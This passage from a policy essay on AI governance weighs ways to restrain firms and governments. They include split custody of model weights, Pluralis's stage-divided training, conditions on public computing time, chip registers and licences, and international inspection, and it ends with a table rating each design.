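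A government could split custody of a model it runs among the agency in charge, the legislature, a court, the national auditor and the developer. A president who appoints the head of the agency would control one share instead of all five. The military would probably accept split custody for retraining a model, which takes weeks anyway, but not for using one in combat.

#### How Pluralis divides a model

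In Pluralis's training network, no participant holds the whole model, because each machine trains only a few layers, called a stage. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a run that lasted more than three weeks and had 303 active participants. Several machines held each stage, so that training could continue when one dropped out.

This protects against a participant stealing the model, because they would have to collect every stage. But it doesn't give participants a say in how the model is used. A holder who objects can leave, and others with the same stage will carry on. Pluralis can still control the project. New machines need authorisation to join, and the company designed the system to save the weights of every stage so that it could move them into ordinary software for testing. Anyone with all the saved stages has the whole model. To turn this into split custody,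 Pluralis would have to give up its ability to collect every stage and let the participants decide together who may use the finished model.

### Public computing with conditions

Governments can also attach conditions to time on public computers, which developers want. A law could require recipients to publish the resulting weights and data, as the Swiss team did with Apertus, or to let outsiders audit the work. The technology is simple because the operator already schedules every job and records how many chips it uses. The operator can refuse an application, stop a job or deny the recipient more time.

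Openness suits research and public services, but it is a poor fit for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and a hospital can't publish its patients' records. An audit is a better condition for such projects. However, the operator has little control over how the weights are used once a recipient has taken them elsewhere, so the contract would also have to cover later versions.

A requirement to open records in exchange for using a public computer matters only to developers who need the computer. Britain's Isambard-AI would add about 0.3% to the computing power that OpenAI used in December 2025, which gives OpenAI no reason to open its records. A start-up or a university might agree, so the requirement would restrain the weakest developers most. A European gigafactory would have more influence, since its planned capacity is about a sixth of what OpenAI used, and a company the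 size of Mistral would find it hard to turn down access.

Whoever assigns computing time gains power as well, and could favour political allies. Forethought recommends that any government-led AI project have a board representing several groups, compulsory outside audits, an expiry date and guaranteed access for others, to prevent one company from controlling it. A public computing programme could adopt the same rules and publish the reasons for each refused request.

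### A new instrument for the state

These designs could make the state more powerful than the companies they restrain. A government could use a register of clusters to identify data centres to seize in a crisis. If every chip needed a licence to operate, officials could shut down the computers of a company that had criticised them. The Anthropic case suggests that this danger is real even in a democracy. Other countries also have reason to worry about American control of their computers. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location software could serve as a back door for the United States, which Nvidia denies. A European hospital might not want its computers to depend on a licence from Washington.

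Dividing the work among several supervisors would reduce the danger. One agency could keep the register, another could inspect, and a court could decide whether to halt anything. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have moved in this direction. Their first draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, but a revised outline from November sets a federal minimum and generally lets states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). California could then act even if Washington protected a favoured company. But as with the five keyholders, several supervisors are safer than one only if different people appoint them.

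Legislators can also limit what the state collects, since a government can't misuse records it doesn't have. To check a compute threshold, the government needs to know the chip-hours used and the customer's identity, but not the customer's prompts or code. To enforce export controls, it needs to know a chip's country more than its address. But collecting less means the government learns less. It can't tell from chip-hours whether a company is training a medical model or training a model to hack, so someone has to look more closely at the largest runs. Embedded evaluators can do that without giving the state a copy of everything they see.

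International verification would address the fear that one country controls the off-switch. Ansari takes as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals on nuclear equipment to reveal whether anyone has opened it. The seals don't have to be unbreakable, so they are much easier to make than a chip that no government can tamper with. But the tools a treaty would need most, such as reliable metering, are the least developed. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors near their clusters, and the United States and China are unlikely to do so for military ones.

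The objection is much stronger against remote disabling than against counting chip-hours. A government that abuses a register still has to send someone to the data centre, where the owner can call a lawyer. If every chip had to check for a licence, the government could disable chips everywhere at once, before a court had heard the case. A cautious legislature would start with reporting and outside evaluators, and introduce chip licences only once a court or an international body could control them.

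The table rates how well each design would restrain a firm, a government and an unknown third party (someone regulators haven't identified, such as a smuggler or thief).

| Design | A firm | A government | An unknown third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Moderate: reveals large runs, but mostly through the firm's own figures | Weak, unless the register includes state clusters and outsiders can read it | Weak: people in hiding don't register |
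| Chips that report location or use | Weak now; moderate if metering works | Weak at home; gives the American government more power abroad | Moderate: can expose smuggled new chips, but not older ones without the software |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate: they see a lot and can publish, but can't stop anything | Weak, unless the law gives them access to secret systems | None |
| Split custody | Strong if the holders are independent and the hardware is secure | Strong on the same conditions, but hard to get a government to accept | Moderate against theft; none against someone who already has a copy or trains another model |
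| Public computing with conditions | Weak for the largest firms; moderate for small ones | Moderate if an independent board assigns the time | None |
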